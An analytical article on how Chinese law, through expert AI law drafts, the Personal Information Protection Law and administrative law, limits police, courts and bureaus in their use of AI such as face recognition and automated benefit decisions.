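# Chinese legal scholars on limiting the government's use of AI by law

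## How Chinese law reaches the state's own use of AI

Police forces, courts and local governments in China use artificial intelligence (AI) in their ordinary work. Chinese legal scholars disagree about how far the law should limit this use and which law should set the limits. Some would write limits into a national AI law, which China does not yet have. Others rely on the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, or on administrative law, the rules on how public authorities must act and how people can challenge them.

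The Chinese legal term for such a body is "state organ" (国家机关), meaning a body that exercises state power, such as a ministry, a local government, a police force, a court or a procuratorate (the office that prosecutes crimes and supervises whether other public bodies follow the law). State ownership alone does not make a body a state organ. A state-owned bank, for example, is not one because it sells banking services rather than exercising state power.

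Traffic police use cameras that read number plates and record offences, so a driver may first learn of running a red light when the fine arrives. Police also use face recognition on cameras in streets and stations to find wanted people. A welfare office can use software to compare what claimants declare with records of their cars, property and bank accounts, and to set aside claims that do not match. Scholars use the term "automated administration" (自动化行政) for cases where a computer system carries out some or all of the steps of an official act, including the decision. Drivers and claimants did not sign up for these systems and cannot switch to another provider.

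### Why rules for suppliers leave a gap

Most of China's existing AI rules bind the companies that supply AI. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, treats a register as central to these rules. Providers of certain recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (deepfake) tools and generative AI must file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before they offer services in the country. By August 2024 the register held more than 2,500 entries. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a practitioners' guide online in August 2026, describes the rules on generative AI as covering providers that serve the Chinese public.

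If a city's police force buys a face recognition system, the company that sells it may have duties about security or training data. But the police decide whether to point the cameras at a public square, how long to keep the images, and what an officer must check before acting on a match. Rules for the seller do not cover those decisions. A model that a government office builds for its own staff may fall outside the generative AI rules altogether, since nobody offers it to the public. The rules can still apply to a state organ when it is itself a provider. A city government that runs a chatbot for residents, for example, is supplying a service much as a company would.

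The rules' low rank is a further difficulty. Wang and colleagues describe four tiers of Chinese legislation, from highest to lowest: laws passed by the national legislature, regulations of the State Council (China's cabinet), departmental and local rules, and lesser official documents. The CAC's rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI are departmental rules. An agency writes such rules within its own remit, and the CAC's remit seems unlikely to cover how courts decide cases or how detectives investigate. A limit meant to bind every state organ would more naturally come from a law.

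Enforcement has followed the same pattern. In April 2026, according to Legal 500, the CAC began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications, targeting missing filings, weak security review, poor control of training data, unlabelled generated content and the spread of false information. These are mostly failings of businesses that offer AI to the public. China also has no dedicated AI regulator, and existing ministries share the work. One of them, the Ministry of Public Security, pursues AI-enabled fraud and deepfake offences and also heads the police forces that run the cameras.

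### Three bodies of law

A future AI law could set duties for both state organs and companies. It could cover any AI system, whatever data it uses and whatever kind of decision it supports. There is no official text, so scholars who favour this route debate other scholars' drafts.

The PIPL applies to state organs as well as companies, and it has separate articles for them. Its key idea for the state is "statutory duties" (法定职责), the tasks that law assigns to an organ, which can justify handling personal data without consent. The PIPL covers AI only where personal data is involved, so it would mostly not apply to software that ranks roads for repair. In Webster and Zhou's August 2023 forum, *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, the lawyer Hunter Dorwart wrote that to his knowledge nobody had yet enforced the PIPL's provisions on automated decisions.

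Administrative law focuses on official acts, such as a fine or the refusal of a benefit, and on whether the administrative organ had the power to act and followed the proper procedure. A person who objects to an act can bring administrative litigation, in which a court reviews whether the act was lawful. This body of law developed for decisions by human officials, and much of the scholarly argument is about how well it fits decisions by machines.

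### Expert drafts

An expert draft (专家建议稿) is a complete bill that scholars write, either on their own initiative or at an official body's request. It has no legal force, and the legislature does not have to use any of it. Several drafts can compete, and Global Times, a state-run newspaper, reported in March 2024 that scholars usually supply two or three before an important law passes.

AI has already reached that number. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, published version 1.0 of its Model Law on 15 August 2023, version 1.1 about three weeks later, version 2.0 in April 2024 and version 3.0 in June 2025. Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law and six colleagues from other institutions released a rival text, the Scholars' Draft, on 16 March 2024. In October 2026 the law school of Zhejiang University and three research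 institutes published another, also numbered 1.0. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) introduces the Zhejiang draft through disputes between private parties: whether an AI company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, who is responsible for a chatbot's errors, and how the victim of a face-swapped video can gather evidence. Scholars the magazine interviewed said the draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many steps before launch.

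It is hard to predict how much influence such a text will have. Graham Webster, introducing the 2023 forum, wrote that some expert drafts feed directly into legislative work, and that their influence can be seen in the official draft the legislature later releases for comment. Others have little effect. Webster's example is the personal information law. A government office asked a team under Zhou Hanhua, a CASS scholar, to work on the subject, and the team produced a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years. When officials resumed it in the late 2010s, technology and the surrounding law had changed so much that the old text was no longer suitable, and little of it is visible in the PIPL of 2021.

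Wang and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. They cite the PIPL as a case in which experts substantially shaped Chinese legislation, and they support this with an interview with Zhou Hanhua, the kind of source Webster also uses. Both readings can be right if experts influenced the law through advice and argument but the law did not keep the 2005 wording. The law also departed from expert advice on at least one point. Mingli Shi, another contributor to the forum, recalled that Zhou had argued for a new agency devoted to personal data. The PIPL instead gave the CAC a coordinating role, and in Shi's account supervision remained scattered among several ministries.

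The AI drafts are better evidence of what some well-placed scholars want than of what the legislature will do. Little of the 2005 team's text survived, even though the team was working at official request. In its explanatory note, the CASS team presented version 1.0 only as a reference for legislative work, and Webster called the draft's connection to any eventual law uncertain. Zhang Linghan was more hopeful, telling Global Times in March 2024 that the Scholars' Draft provides directions for future legislation.

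Readers should also keep two people apart. Zhou Hui, deputy director of the CASS research office on cyber and information law, led the team behind the CASS Model Law. Some accounts credit that text to Zhou Hanhua, whose draft was the one on personal information, eighteen years earlier. (The Zhou named alongside Webster is a third person, Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI.)

### The official AI law

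Two bodies publish yearly legislative plans that matter for the official timetable. The State Council prepares many of China's bills, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, debates and passes most laws.

The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft "Artificial Intelligence Law" among the bills it meant to submit to the Standing Committee. The Standing Committee's own plan for 2024 was less definite, listing projects on "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" among the items for preparatory work. Wang and colleagues interpreted the vague wording as a deliberate way to stay flexible while the technology changed. The slow progress since then is consistent with that interpretation, but equally consistent with a disagreement inside the government.

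AI legislation was again on the NPC Standing Committee's plans for 2025 and 2026. *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026) sorts its projects into lists, which give a good indication of how near each project is to becoming law. There are 15 bills for continued debate and 19 for a first reading. After these is a preparatory list of projects for the bodies concerned to research and draft, with debate to follow if circumstances allow. That list names six new statutes and sixteen revisions, and ends with four broad subjects, including AI, that do not have the title of a law.

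Legislation passed later that year followed the ranking. On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee adopted a revised Water Law and laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation by procuratorates and activities in Antarctica, all four of which had been on the two upper lists. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) mentions no AI law from that session, though lawmakers did ratify an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

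The same plan contains other projects that could affect the state's use of AI. Revisions of the Government Procurement Law, which governs how public bodies buy things, and of the Road Traffic Safety Law were due for a first reading. Revisions of the People's Police Law and the State Compensation Law are on the preparatory list, along with AI. The plan gives only titles, so it is unclear whether any of these revisions will deal with AI. They might matter as much as an AI law would to a driver fined on camera evidence or someone police detain after a false match.

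One AI provision is already law, Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature added in 2025. According to the Legal 500 guide, it requires the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethical governance, risk prevention and security supervision, and it sets no detailed compliance duties. The article thus makes the state a promoter and supervisor of AI but, as the guide describes it, gives a person little to use against a state organ that has used AI badly. It matters more as a statutory basis for later AI rules.

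Officials have meanwhile promised to move faster. The State Council's 2026 plan, published on 11 May, calls for faster progress on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, according to *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (李, 2026), an interview piece in the newspaper Legal Daily. At the end of July the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, said it would speed up work on the AI law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, repeated the promise, this time for "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, and said laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important areas of application would accompany it. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the remarks the next day and noted that China still had no unified national law on AI. Legal 500 had found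 that no official draft was public either.

Some scholars think the delay is sensible. In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the CASS Institute of Law, defended making separate rules for separate fields first and passing a unified law once conditions are ripe. Zhi argued that uses of AI differ widely between industries, that a law covering everything risks being reduced to general principles, and that court cases and local experiments can supply experience for a national statute. On this view, the timing of such a law depends on how well legislators understand the technology, its uses and the existing rules.

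In the interview, Zhi listed what AI legislation should address over the next three to five years: the flow of data and computing power, a higher legal rank for the rules on algorithm filing and security assessment, clearer liability for developers, providers and users, and China's role in global governance. Dai Xin, a deputy dean of Peking University Law School, wanted the law to specify who decides which questions of AI governance, and by what procedure. Both spoke of protecting the public, and Zhi specifically mentioned privacy and algorithmic discrimination, but neither raised the government's own use of AI.

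## Writing limits into an AI law: the two expert drafts

Both expert drafts apply to state organs, but only the Scholars' Draft has an article on how they may use AI. Version 1.0 of the CASS Model Law encourages state organs to adopt AI and leaves their use of it to general principles. Both texts place most of their detailed duties on providers, so they only partly close the gap left by the existing rules for suppliers.

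### What the Scholars' Draft requires

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a draft law with 96 articles on developing, providing and using AI. Any organisation, including a state organ, can be a provider, which supplies an AI product or service, or a user, which uses one. Article 84 expressly requires state organs to comply with the law when they develop, provide or use AI.

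Article 69 contains the main limit on government. State organs that use AI to carry out administrative actions must respect legality, reasonableness and proportionality, and they may treat AI-based decisions only as a reference. Proportionality means that a measure must suit its purpose, do no more harm than necessary and achieve enough to justify that harm. Officials in China already have to act lawfully and reasonably, so the new element is the "reference only" rule. A bureau may consult a model's output when considering whether to refuse a licence, but an official has to make the decision.

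The draft does not define "reference". An official who reads the whole file and one who approves hundreds of recommendations in an afternoon could both claim to have followed the rule, and whether the second had really decided anything would be a question for administrative law. Article 69 also does not require the organ to tell people that it used AI or to record the model's recommendations. The draft is stricter with employers, who under Article 37 must inform workers about the scope, basic functions and legal basis of their AI, and may not punish or dismiss anyone "based solely on AI".

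The article is narrowed further by the phrase "administrative actions", which covers fines, licences and benefits. Chinese law generally treats criminal investigation separately, so a detective who uses face recognition to identify a suspect may fall outside Article 69, though the rest of the draft would still apply.

Article 70, which applies to courts, confines AI to assisting trials and again allows its decisions to be used only as a reference. Users may stop interacting with the AI at any time. This would help a litigant talking to a court's chatbot, but probably not one whose judge runs the case file through a model, because the judge is then the user.

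Two further articles apply to both public and private bodies. Under Article 74, anyone who processes biometric information with AI needs a specific purpose and sufficient necessity, and must prefer a non-biometric method that would do the same job. An office that can check identity cards at the door would have difficulty justifying face scans, while police looking for a fugitive in a crowded station could justify them more easily because few other methods would work. Article 76 permits social credit scoring, which rates people or organisations for trustworthiness, as long as it serves credit quality and risk management and does not infringe equal access to public services.

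Article 95 leaves military AI to separate rules from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Han Xuzhi, one of the drafters, explained why in a journal symposium, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024). Han wrote that the military could not fully meet the law's duties, report directly to civilian departments, or accept supervision from AI regulators. Much the same is true of state security agencies, but the draft does not exclude them or the police, so as written it covers some of the most sensitive uses of AI by the state.

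Another exclusion in Article 95 could weaken that coverage. The law would not apply to "free and open-source AI". Han defended this as relief for people who provide open-source models and cannot control how others use them. But the wording is broader than that reason, so a bureau that downloads a free model and uses it to rank benefit claims could argue that it is exempt from the whole law, although Han's explanation does not support that argument.

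The draft treats state organs more leniently than companies. In serious cases a company could be fined up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 per cent of its annual turnover. When a state organ breaks the law, under Article 84 its superior organ or an AI oversight department orders it to correct the violation, and the officials responsible face administrative sanctions. The PIPL has a similar rule on correction by superiors. The oversight departments add only limited independence, because Article 59 gives the job to existing ministries, each in its own field. For a city police force, the oversight department would presumably be its own superior, the Ministry of Public Security.

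### A subsidy refused on a score

Suppose a city bureau buys a model that scores subsidy applications for fraud risk. One applicant gets a bad score, and the bureau refuses the subsidy. The company that sold the model is the provider, and the bureau is the user.

Article 35 lets anyone whose rights an AI product may significantly affect ask the provider for an explanation, reject a decision made solely through AI, and ask the provider to redo the decision with human participation. This is of limited use to the applicant because the provider here is the company. It can explain how the model weighs bank records and tax returns, but not why the bureau found the score persuasive, and it has no power to grant the subsidy.

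The right in Article 35 to reject a fully automated decision does not specify who must honour it, so the applicant could try to use it against the bureau. The bureau would answer that an official signed the refusal, so AI did not decide alone. Article 69 makes this answer easier to give because it requires the bureau to keep an official in the process, and that official's involvement, however small, takes the decision outside this right.

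Article 40 has the same limitation. It lets a person sue a provider company for rejecting a request or failing to deal with it in time.

Article 69 would still give the applicant an extra argument in administrative litigation over the refusal, namely that the bureau treated the score as the decision. This would be hard to prove. Article 41 requires developers and providers, but not users, to keep logs, so the best evidence may be on the company's servers. Article 6 does require users to explain the purpose and main workings of their AI "in an appropriate manner", but it does not give the applicant a right to demand this. The applicant could also complain to an oversight department. Article 86 makes a user at fault liable for damage, but other laws take precedence, and the State Compensation Law would probably govern a claim against the bureau.

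Applicants are better protected if the bureau runs an online service in which its own model assesses residents' applications, because the bureau then counts as a provider. It must assess the system for bias and other risks before launch, keep the report for at least three years, and tell users about the system's limits and their own remedies. An applicant can demand an explanation from the bureau itself and a new decision with a person involved, and can sue if the bureau refuses or stalls. If the system has harmed many people, a procuratorate could bring public-interest litigation under Article 92, which covers only the provision of AI.

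So the applicant's rights depend on how the bureau obtained its software. A bureau that buys a scoring model owes the applicant less than one that offers the service itself, even if both refuse the same person for the same reason. It is also unclear whether a bureau that builds a model only for its own staff counts as a provider, since the draft defines providers only as those who "provide AI products and services".

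This seems to be more a drafting flaw than a deliberate choice to exempt the state. Han argued that an AI law should focus on relationships between parties with unequal digital capability, a description that fits a bureau and a subsidy applicant well. Extending Articles 35 and 40 to any user that makes decisions about other people would close most of the gap.

### The CASS Model Law and its missing wording

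The English text of version 1.0, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), treats the state mainly as a promoter and regulator of AI. Article 22 encourages government agencies, public institutions and state-owned enterprises to take the lead in piloting AI in government services and public management. They should give priority to buying safe and reliable products. The Model Law has no counterpart to Article 69 of the Scholars' Draft.

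Some general principles apply to users, and therefore to state organs. Humans must be able to supervise and control AI continuously, and users must not subject people to unreasonable differential treatment. But the fines and other penalties in Article 61 apply only to researching, developing and providing AI, so a bureau that breached these principles merely by using AI would not face those penalties.

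Under Article 70, state bodies that fail to perform their duties under the law must make corrections when their superiors or the national AI regulator order it, and responsible officials face punishment. But those duties are mostly to supervise AI, not to limit the state's own use of it. The article's last paragraph, which protects staff when a problem is not the fault of administrative law enforcement, also suggests that the drafters had negligent regulators in mind. By contrast, the equivalent article in the Scholars' Draft begins with the state organ's own AI activities.

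The subsidy applicant would do worse under version 1.0. Article 36 gives AI users the right to an explanation. If the bureau buys the scoring model, the bureau is the user, so it can ask the company for an explanation but the applicant cannot. If residents apply through the bureau's own AI service, the bureau becomes a provider, because version 1.0 also counts non-commercial services to the public. The applicant can then demand an explanation and complain about an unreasonable one, but Article 36 gives no right to a new decision by a human.

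The Model Law's one institutional advantage is that it would create a National AI Office, which could stand outside the chain of command of any bureau it corrected. Such an office could be useful in a law that gave state organs clear duties as users of AI.

Version 1.0 also had few outright limits. Hunter Dorwart noted in the forum by Webster and Zhou that it contained no list of prohibited applications. Its "negative list" identified AI products that needed a permit before anyone developed or supplied them. A police force buying a listed product would not need a permit to use it.

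Zhou Hui, who led the CASS team, indicated in the May 2024 symposium that version 2.0 distinguished developers, providers and users, and also added special duties for state organs and platform operators because of their particular position as providers and users of AI. Wang and colleagues likewise list specific obligations for state bodies among the changes from version 1.0. Their account is not fully independent, since Di Xingsi, Zhu Lingfeng and others in their group are also among the thirty people credited with version 3.0.

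Neither account quotes the duties, and their wording was not available for comparison. The description published with *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) mentions the obligations of developers and providers but not those of state organs. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, June 2025) added protection for whistleblowers and clauses on end users' rights, but its description does not mention state organs either. Zhou Hui's brief remark is consistent with a large change from version 1.0, such as a duty to explain each decision to the person affected, or with almost no change, such as a duty to use AI "safely".

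### Why the drafters want the state to use AI

Six of the seven drafters of the Scholars' Draft wrote for the symposium alongside Zhou Hui. They largely agreed that an AI law should promote the technology as well as control it. Zhou expected trials by state organs to help AI spread, and listed them with computing infrastructure, public databases, government funding and procurement as ways to support innovation. Government purchases can give developers early customers and practical problems to work on. Similarly, Article 28 of the Scholars' Draft promotes AI in government services, and Article 29 directs public buyers to favour safe and reliable products.

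Officials have since moved ahead without an AI law. Lin (2025), in *New Stage in China's Digital Governance Transformation*, reports that the CAC released a guideline in October 2025 on using large AI models across government. The introduction to CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence* describes official encouragement to use AI to speed up paperwork, make surveillance more effective and predict events such as natural disasters. The guide also warns agencies against careless adoption and urges lower-level governments to use the same systems as their superiors. If a city bureau used its province's system, the Scholars' Draft could treat the province as the provider and the bureau as the user. Our subsidy applicant would then have to ask the province to explain the city's decision.

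The state can adopt AI early under strict limits. State organs that go first need those limits more, because they will encounter the failures first. Version 1.0 encouraged state organs to go first but contained almost nothing about those failures, which may be why the CASS team later added duties.

Yang Jianjun, another drafter of the Scholars' Draft, valued AI for monitoring public safety, investigating new kinds of crime and countering terrorism, and argued that its development would improve the country's overall security. But Yang also wanted legislators to pay special attention to AI used for law enforcement. The law, Yang wrote, should ban certain evaluations of individuals based on biometric data such as faces or fingerprints, and prevent social scoring, emotion detection at work and in education, and the use of deepfakes. Yang pointed to Britain, where even police face recognition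 is subject to human rights and equality law, and to the European Union's strict controls on face recognition in public places.

The Scholars' Draft is much milder than this. Article 74 requires biometric processing to meet tests of purpose and necessity but bans no category of evaluation. Article 76 allows social credit scoring and restricts its effects. Article 37 protects workers' privacy but has no rule on emotion detection. Yang's essay does not explain the difference. The draft was written jointly, and the other drafters may have preferred conditions to bans, or the group may have thought bans were unlikely to survive the legislative process. Either way, the essay is better evidence of Yang's own views than of what the seven drafters could agree on.

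### The case for a short clause

Several of the drafters favored short provisions because they expected other laws to supply the detail. Cheng Ying, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, argued in the symposium that the AI law was "better broad than detailed" (宜粗不宜细). It would state principles, and laws for particular sectors would supply the rest. Zheng Zhifeng expected the law to deliberately leave gaps for later legislation to fill. Zheng described the draft's chapter on special uses, including those in administration and the courts, as stating the typical problem in each field and guiding future laws.

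Zhang Linghan took a similar view of the whole statute in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024), proposing a law in the style of "general provisions" (总则式), the opening part of a code, which sets out the rules common to the rest. The law would aim to promote development and be designed to put people first, and legislators would improve the system step by step as the technology changed.

This is a reasonable strategy for regulating government use of AI. Tax offices, traffic police and hospitals use AI for very different tasks, and a detailed procedure for one could be useless for another. A short clause could bind all administrative organs. It would rank above ministry rules and official guidelines, and would not need amending whenever the software changed. It would also keep an official answerable for each decision, so a bureau could not simply blame its model. Courts would have a national standard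 to apply even before more specific rules existed.

But Article 69 gives people no notice that an organ has used AI and no record of what the model recommended, and without these a principle is of limited use to them. If the matter does come to light, a superior organ or a ministry can order a correction, but the superior organ may have chosen the system and the ministry may have promoted it. Wang Yi, an editor at the CASS Institute of Law who was not among the credited drafters, argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) that law builds trust by defining rights and duties, drawing limits and securing remedies. Of these, Article 69 draws a limit but leaves the remedy to other laws.

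Nobody in the symposium answers this objection directly. Zheng comes closest, saying that later legislation can fill the blanks. That reply would be more convincing if the drafters had been equally brief about companies. They were plainly willing to write procedure when they thought it necessary, since the seventeen articles of Chapter IV, on developers and providers, include deadlines for registration, yearly risk assessments for critical AI and rules on who must report what.

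The draft also doesn't make anyone responsible for filling this gap. Article 43 requires the State Council's AI oversight departments to write the rules for reporting serious security incidents, but Article 69 has no similar requirement. Ministries could use their general power under Article 60 to make rules for their own fields, but then the Ministry of Public Security would write the rules for police AI.

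An outside enforcer would be easier to add. Article 92 already lets procuratorates sue over the unlawful provision of AI when it harms many people. If the drafters extended the article to unlawful use, a procuratorate could sue over a bureau's use of a scoring system, even one the bureau had bought from a company.

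## Relying on the Personal Information Protection Law

The PIPL is already in force. Its duties fall on whoever decides why and how to handle personal data, so it covers a public body that buys its AI as fully as one that builds it. In the subsidy case, the bureau makes those decisions, so the applicant can make demands of the bureau itself. The Scholars' Draft allows this only when the bureau is a provider. But state organs may handle personal data without consent when their statutory duties make it necessary, so the strength of the law depends largely on how precisely those duties must be defined.

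### What the articles require

The Personal Information Protection Law has a separate section on state organs (Articles 33 to 37). Article 33 applies the whole law to them except where the section sets a special rule. Article 36 requires them to store personal data in China and to carry out a security assessment before sending any abroad. Article 37 extends the section to organisations that manage public affairs under a law or regulation, such as a public university when it awards degrees.

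Article 34 sets the main limit. A state organ that handles data for its statutory duties must follow the "authority and procedures prescribed by laws and administrative regulations" and go no further than those duties require. The State Council issues administrative regulations, so a ministry's own rule does not appear to be enough.

Article 13 lists consent first among the grounds for handling personal data, but it also allows handling without consent when necessary for statutory duties or in a public health emergency. Zhao Hong (2022) defends this exemption in *告知同意在政府履职行为中的适用与限制*, a study of notice and consent in government work. Zhao argues that individuals' control over their data sometimes has to yield to the public interest, and that people facing an official are rarely free to refuse anyway. If the police needed a suspect's agreement, the suspect would also have time to hide or delete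 evidence.

Zhao points out that a state organ that does not need consent must normally still tell people what it is doing with their data. Article 18 waives notice where a law or administrative regulation requires secrecy or makes notice unnecessary. Article 35 adds a wider exception for state organs whenever notice would hinder their duties. Zhao's example is a tax inspection, where a warning would give the taxpayer a chance to alter or destroy the books. The organ itself decides whether notice would hinder its duties, and Zhao considers the legal control over that decision quite loose.

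Wang Xixin (2026), in *China*, a survey chapter on automated administration, explains why the rules on automated decisions apply to state organs even though they are outside the state-organ section. Article 33 applies the general rules wherever that section has no special rule, and it has none on automated decisions. Under Article 24, a state organ's automated decisions must be transparent and fair. People can ask for an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and can refuse such a decision if a system made it alone. The subsidy applicant could therefore ask the bureau for an explanation. The right to refuse has the same weakness as in the Scholars' Draft, because the bureau can answer that an official signed the letter.

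Jamie Horsley's *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (DigiChina, 2021) describes an article in the first official draft that would have stopped state organs from giving personal data to anyone else, including other state organs, without consent or legal authorisation. The final section on state organs lacks this important limit. The law's general rules on sharing still apply, but state organs may not need consent under those rules either when they are carrying out statutory duties. A police force that wants photographs from another department's files therefore has to meet much the same test as one that takes the photographs itself.

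### How specific a power must be

Zhao argues that whether a body is exempt from the consent requirement depends on the power it is exercising, so a ministry is not exempt simply because it is a ministry. A private body can also be exempt when it carries out a public task, as banks do when they check customers under anti-money-laundering rules.

Cases are easiest when a law expressly allows the collection of personal information. The Criminal Procedure Law, for instance, lets investigators take fingerprints, blood and urine to establish the characteristics of a victim or suspect, and the Resident Identity Card Law requires applicants to register their fingerprints. Other laws grant a power that officials could not use without collecting data, even though they do not mention data. For example, police may stop and question a person they suspect of an offence. Questioning is itself a way of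 collecting information, and Zhao treats the power to question as including the power to collect.

Zhao finds it harder to judge cases where collecting data is only one of several ways for a state organ to do its job. The examples are face recognition and the COVID-19 health codes, which were phone passes that local governments developed with companies and used to restrict movement. Zhao offers no firm rule for whether the organ needs consent in these cases, and says it depends on proportionality, the purpose of the collection and the setting.

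A broader reading would accept a general description of an agency's job as sufficient. The People's Police Law charges the police with preventing crime and keeping public order, and almost any personal data might help with that. Article 13 gives this reading some support because it refers to "duties" rather than "powers".

There is also a policy case for wide state use of data. Shang Xixue (2020), in *超越私权属性的个人信息共享*, argued that a person's absolute control over data should give way to legitimate uses, and that the law should recognise state organs and companies among those with a share in the data. But Shang wrote before the PIPL existed and was advising on what a law should contain, so the article does not establish what Article 13 means. Wang Mingmin (2024), in *自动化行政中的个人信息治理*, also wants data to move efficiently through government. Wang bases the lawful use of data on necessity for statutory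 duties, but supports a right not to be bound by automated decisions.

The stricter reading fits Article 34 better. That article requires a state organ to act within the authority and follow the procedure laid down in a law or administrative regulation, and a general description of an organ's job contains no procedure. The broader reading also makes the word "statutory" almost redundant, since some law describes every state organ's job.

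According to Wang Xixin, Chinese law neither expressly authorises nor expressly forbids automated administration, and the general belief is that agencies may automate part of their decision-making. On that view, a tax office with a clear power to collect bank records, for example, needs no further permission to sort them by algorithm.

In an earlier article, *数字行政与行政职权配置的变革逻辑* (2025), Wang Xixin was more worried about technology's effect on official powers. Administrative law gives each agency its own tasks, but the boundaries between those tasks blur when agencies pool their data and run it through shared models. Power can also shift to the companies that run the infrastructure, where it is hard to hold anyone to account. Wang's remedy starts from the principle that official power must come from law, and adds proper procedure and traceable responsibility. The blurred boundaries are a serious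 problem for the statutory-duties test under either reading, because if the police, the housing office and the health authority share a platform, each can cite its own duty without anyone having to justify the combined use.

### Face recognition on street cameras

Suppose a city's police add facial recognition software to the cameras on its main streets. To find people on a wanted list, the software has to scan every passing face, including those of the thousands of people who are not on it.

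If a general description of police duties is enough, the force can begin scanning without new legislation. Catching wanted people is plainly police work, so the only question left under Article 34 is whether the scanning goes further than that work requires. The police would be the first to decide this, and they could later use the same legal basis to scan for missing persons or people wanted for minor offences.

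If a specific power is necessary, the police's existing powers do not obviously extend to scanning a crowd. The power to take fingerprints and blood concerns victims and suspects, and the power to stop and question concerns people whom an officer already suspects. In that case, the police could keep the cameras but would have to wait for a law or administrative regulation before matching the faces. Zhao's approach falls between these two results. A short operation at one station to find a violent fugitive would be easier to defend than a permanent network across the city, because it would scan fewer people and have a more urgent purpose.

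Article 26 adds conditions under either reading. The English text of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) allows installing cameras and identification equipment in public places only when public security requires it. Whoever installs them must follow the relevant state provisions and put up prominent signs, and may use the images and identities only for public security unless the person concerned gives separate consent.

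Article 26 looks more like an additional limit on face recognition than a grant of power to use it. The force could argue that the article permits face recognition because it mentions identification equipment. But the article sets conditions for such equipment without naming who has the power to use it, and it refers to other state provisions.

How strict the limit is depends on the meaning of "public security" (公共安全), which can also mean public safety. Zhao takes it to cover mainly the prevention of terrorism and violent offences. Under that reading, using the cameras to identify jaywalkers would be difficult to justify, and the police could hardly get separate consent from the people they wanted to fine. If the phrase covers public order in general, jaywalking may well fall within it.

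Face data also counts as sensitive personal information. Zhao argues that even when carrying out official duties, the police would still need the specific purpose, sufficient necessity and strict protective measures that Article 28 requires. A 2024 study of biometric data, *论个人生物识别信息保护中个体权利与公共利益的平衡*, similarly treats legality as the justification for official intrusion into private life and proportionality as the individual's main defence against it.

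Zhao uses a private dispute as an example of excessive face recognition. In 2019 Guo Bing, who held an annual pass to a wildlife park in Hangzhou, sued after the park replaced fingerprint entry with face recognition. Lao Dongyan (2022), in *“人脸识别第一案”判决的法理分析*, reports that the first court awarded Guo 1,038 yuan (about $160) and ordered the park to delete his facial data, but rejected his other claims. Zhao cites the judgments' finding that the technology exceeded what was necessary.

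Lao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, approved of the courts' recognition of a right to deletion but thought they had read the law selectively in favour of industry. Lao thought few people would sue with so little to gain, so businesses would have little to fear. Lao also rejected the idea that technology is neutral, because technology shapes society.

The judgments do not decide what police may do on a street, but Lao's point about neutrality is useful there. Adding face recognition to an existing camera changes what the camera does, because it turns a recording of an unknown pedestrian into a record of where a named person was at a certain time. The change is more than a neutral software update, which is a good reason to demand separate legal authority for the matching, even where the police may lawfully run the camera.

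### The rules of 2025

Two sets of rules that took effect in 2025 deal with these systems more directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security jointly issued the first, the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications*, which took effect on 1 June.

Under Article 2 of the Chinese text, the Measures apply to anyone who uses face recognition to process facial information in China. The article makes no exception for state organs, so as worded the Measures bind the police. Article 4 requires a specific purpose, sufficient necessity, the method that least affects people's rights, and strict protection. These requirements resemble those in Article 74 of the Scholars' Draft, but they are already in force.

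Other provisions seem to be written for businesses. CSET's summary mentions a duty to keep facial data on the device that collected it and off the internet, and a duty to offer another way of logging in to apps and websites. The login requirement has little to do with street cameras, which record pedestrians without a login. Article 2 also exempts the use of facial data for research and for training algorithms, which CSET calls a loophole. A police laboratory developing its own matching software could benefit from that exemption, although the PIPL would still apply to it.

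The scholars quoted in *人脸信息安全保护有了新办法* (2025), a newspaper report on the Measures, also discussed businesses. Cheng Xiao of Tsinghua University criticised a home-renovation company whose shop cameras secretly recorded customers' faces and tracked their visits. Zhang Yong of East China University of Political Science and Law said that people often lack the knowledge to judge the risks before they consent. Both comments assume that a customer has a choice, which someone walking past a police camera does not have.

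The second set of rules is a State Council regulation on public-security video systems, in force since 1 April 2025. It covers camera systems in public places, including those the police use, and it ranks above the Measures. Because it is an administrative regulation, it can provide the authority Article 34 requires. Under the stricter reading, however, a provision that lets police install cameras or view recordings would not authorize them to match faces.

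The stricter reading also has a weakness. Article 34 accepts regulations from the State Council as well as laws, and the State Council heads the government to which the police belong. The executive can therefore give the police a specific power without going to the legislature. Under this reading, the government would still have to state the power openly, so people could argue about its limits, but no one outside the government would need to agree to it.

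### Enforcement against state organs

When a state organ breaks the PIPL, Article 68 makes its superior organ or the data protection departments responsible for having the violation corrected. The officials responsible can face disciplinary measures, but the article provides no fine for the organ. For the police, the likely supervisor is again the Ministry of Public Security, which helped write the face recognition rules.

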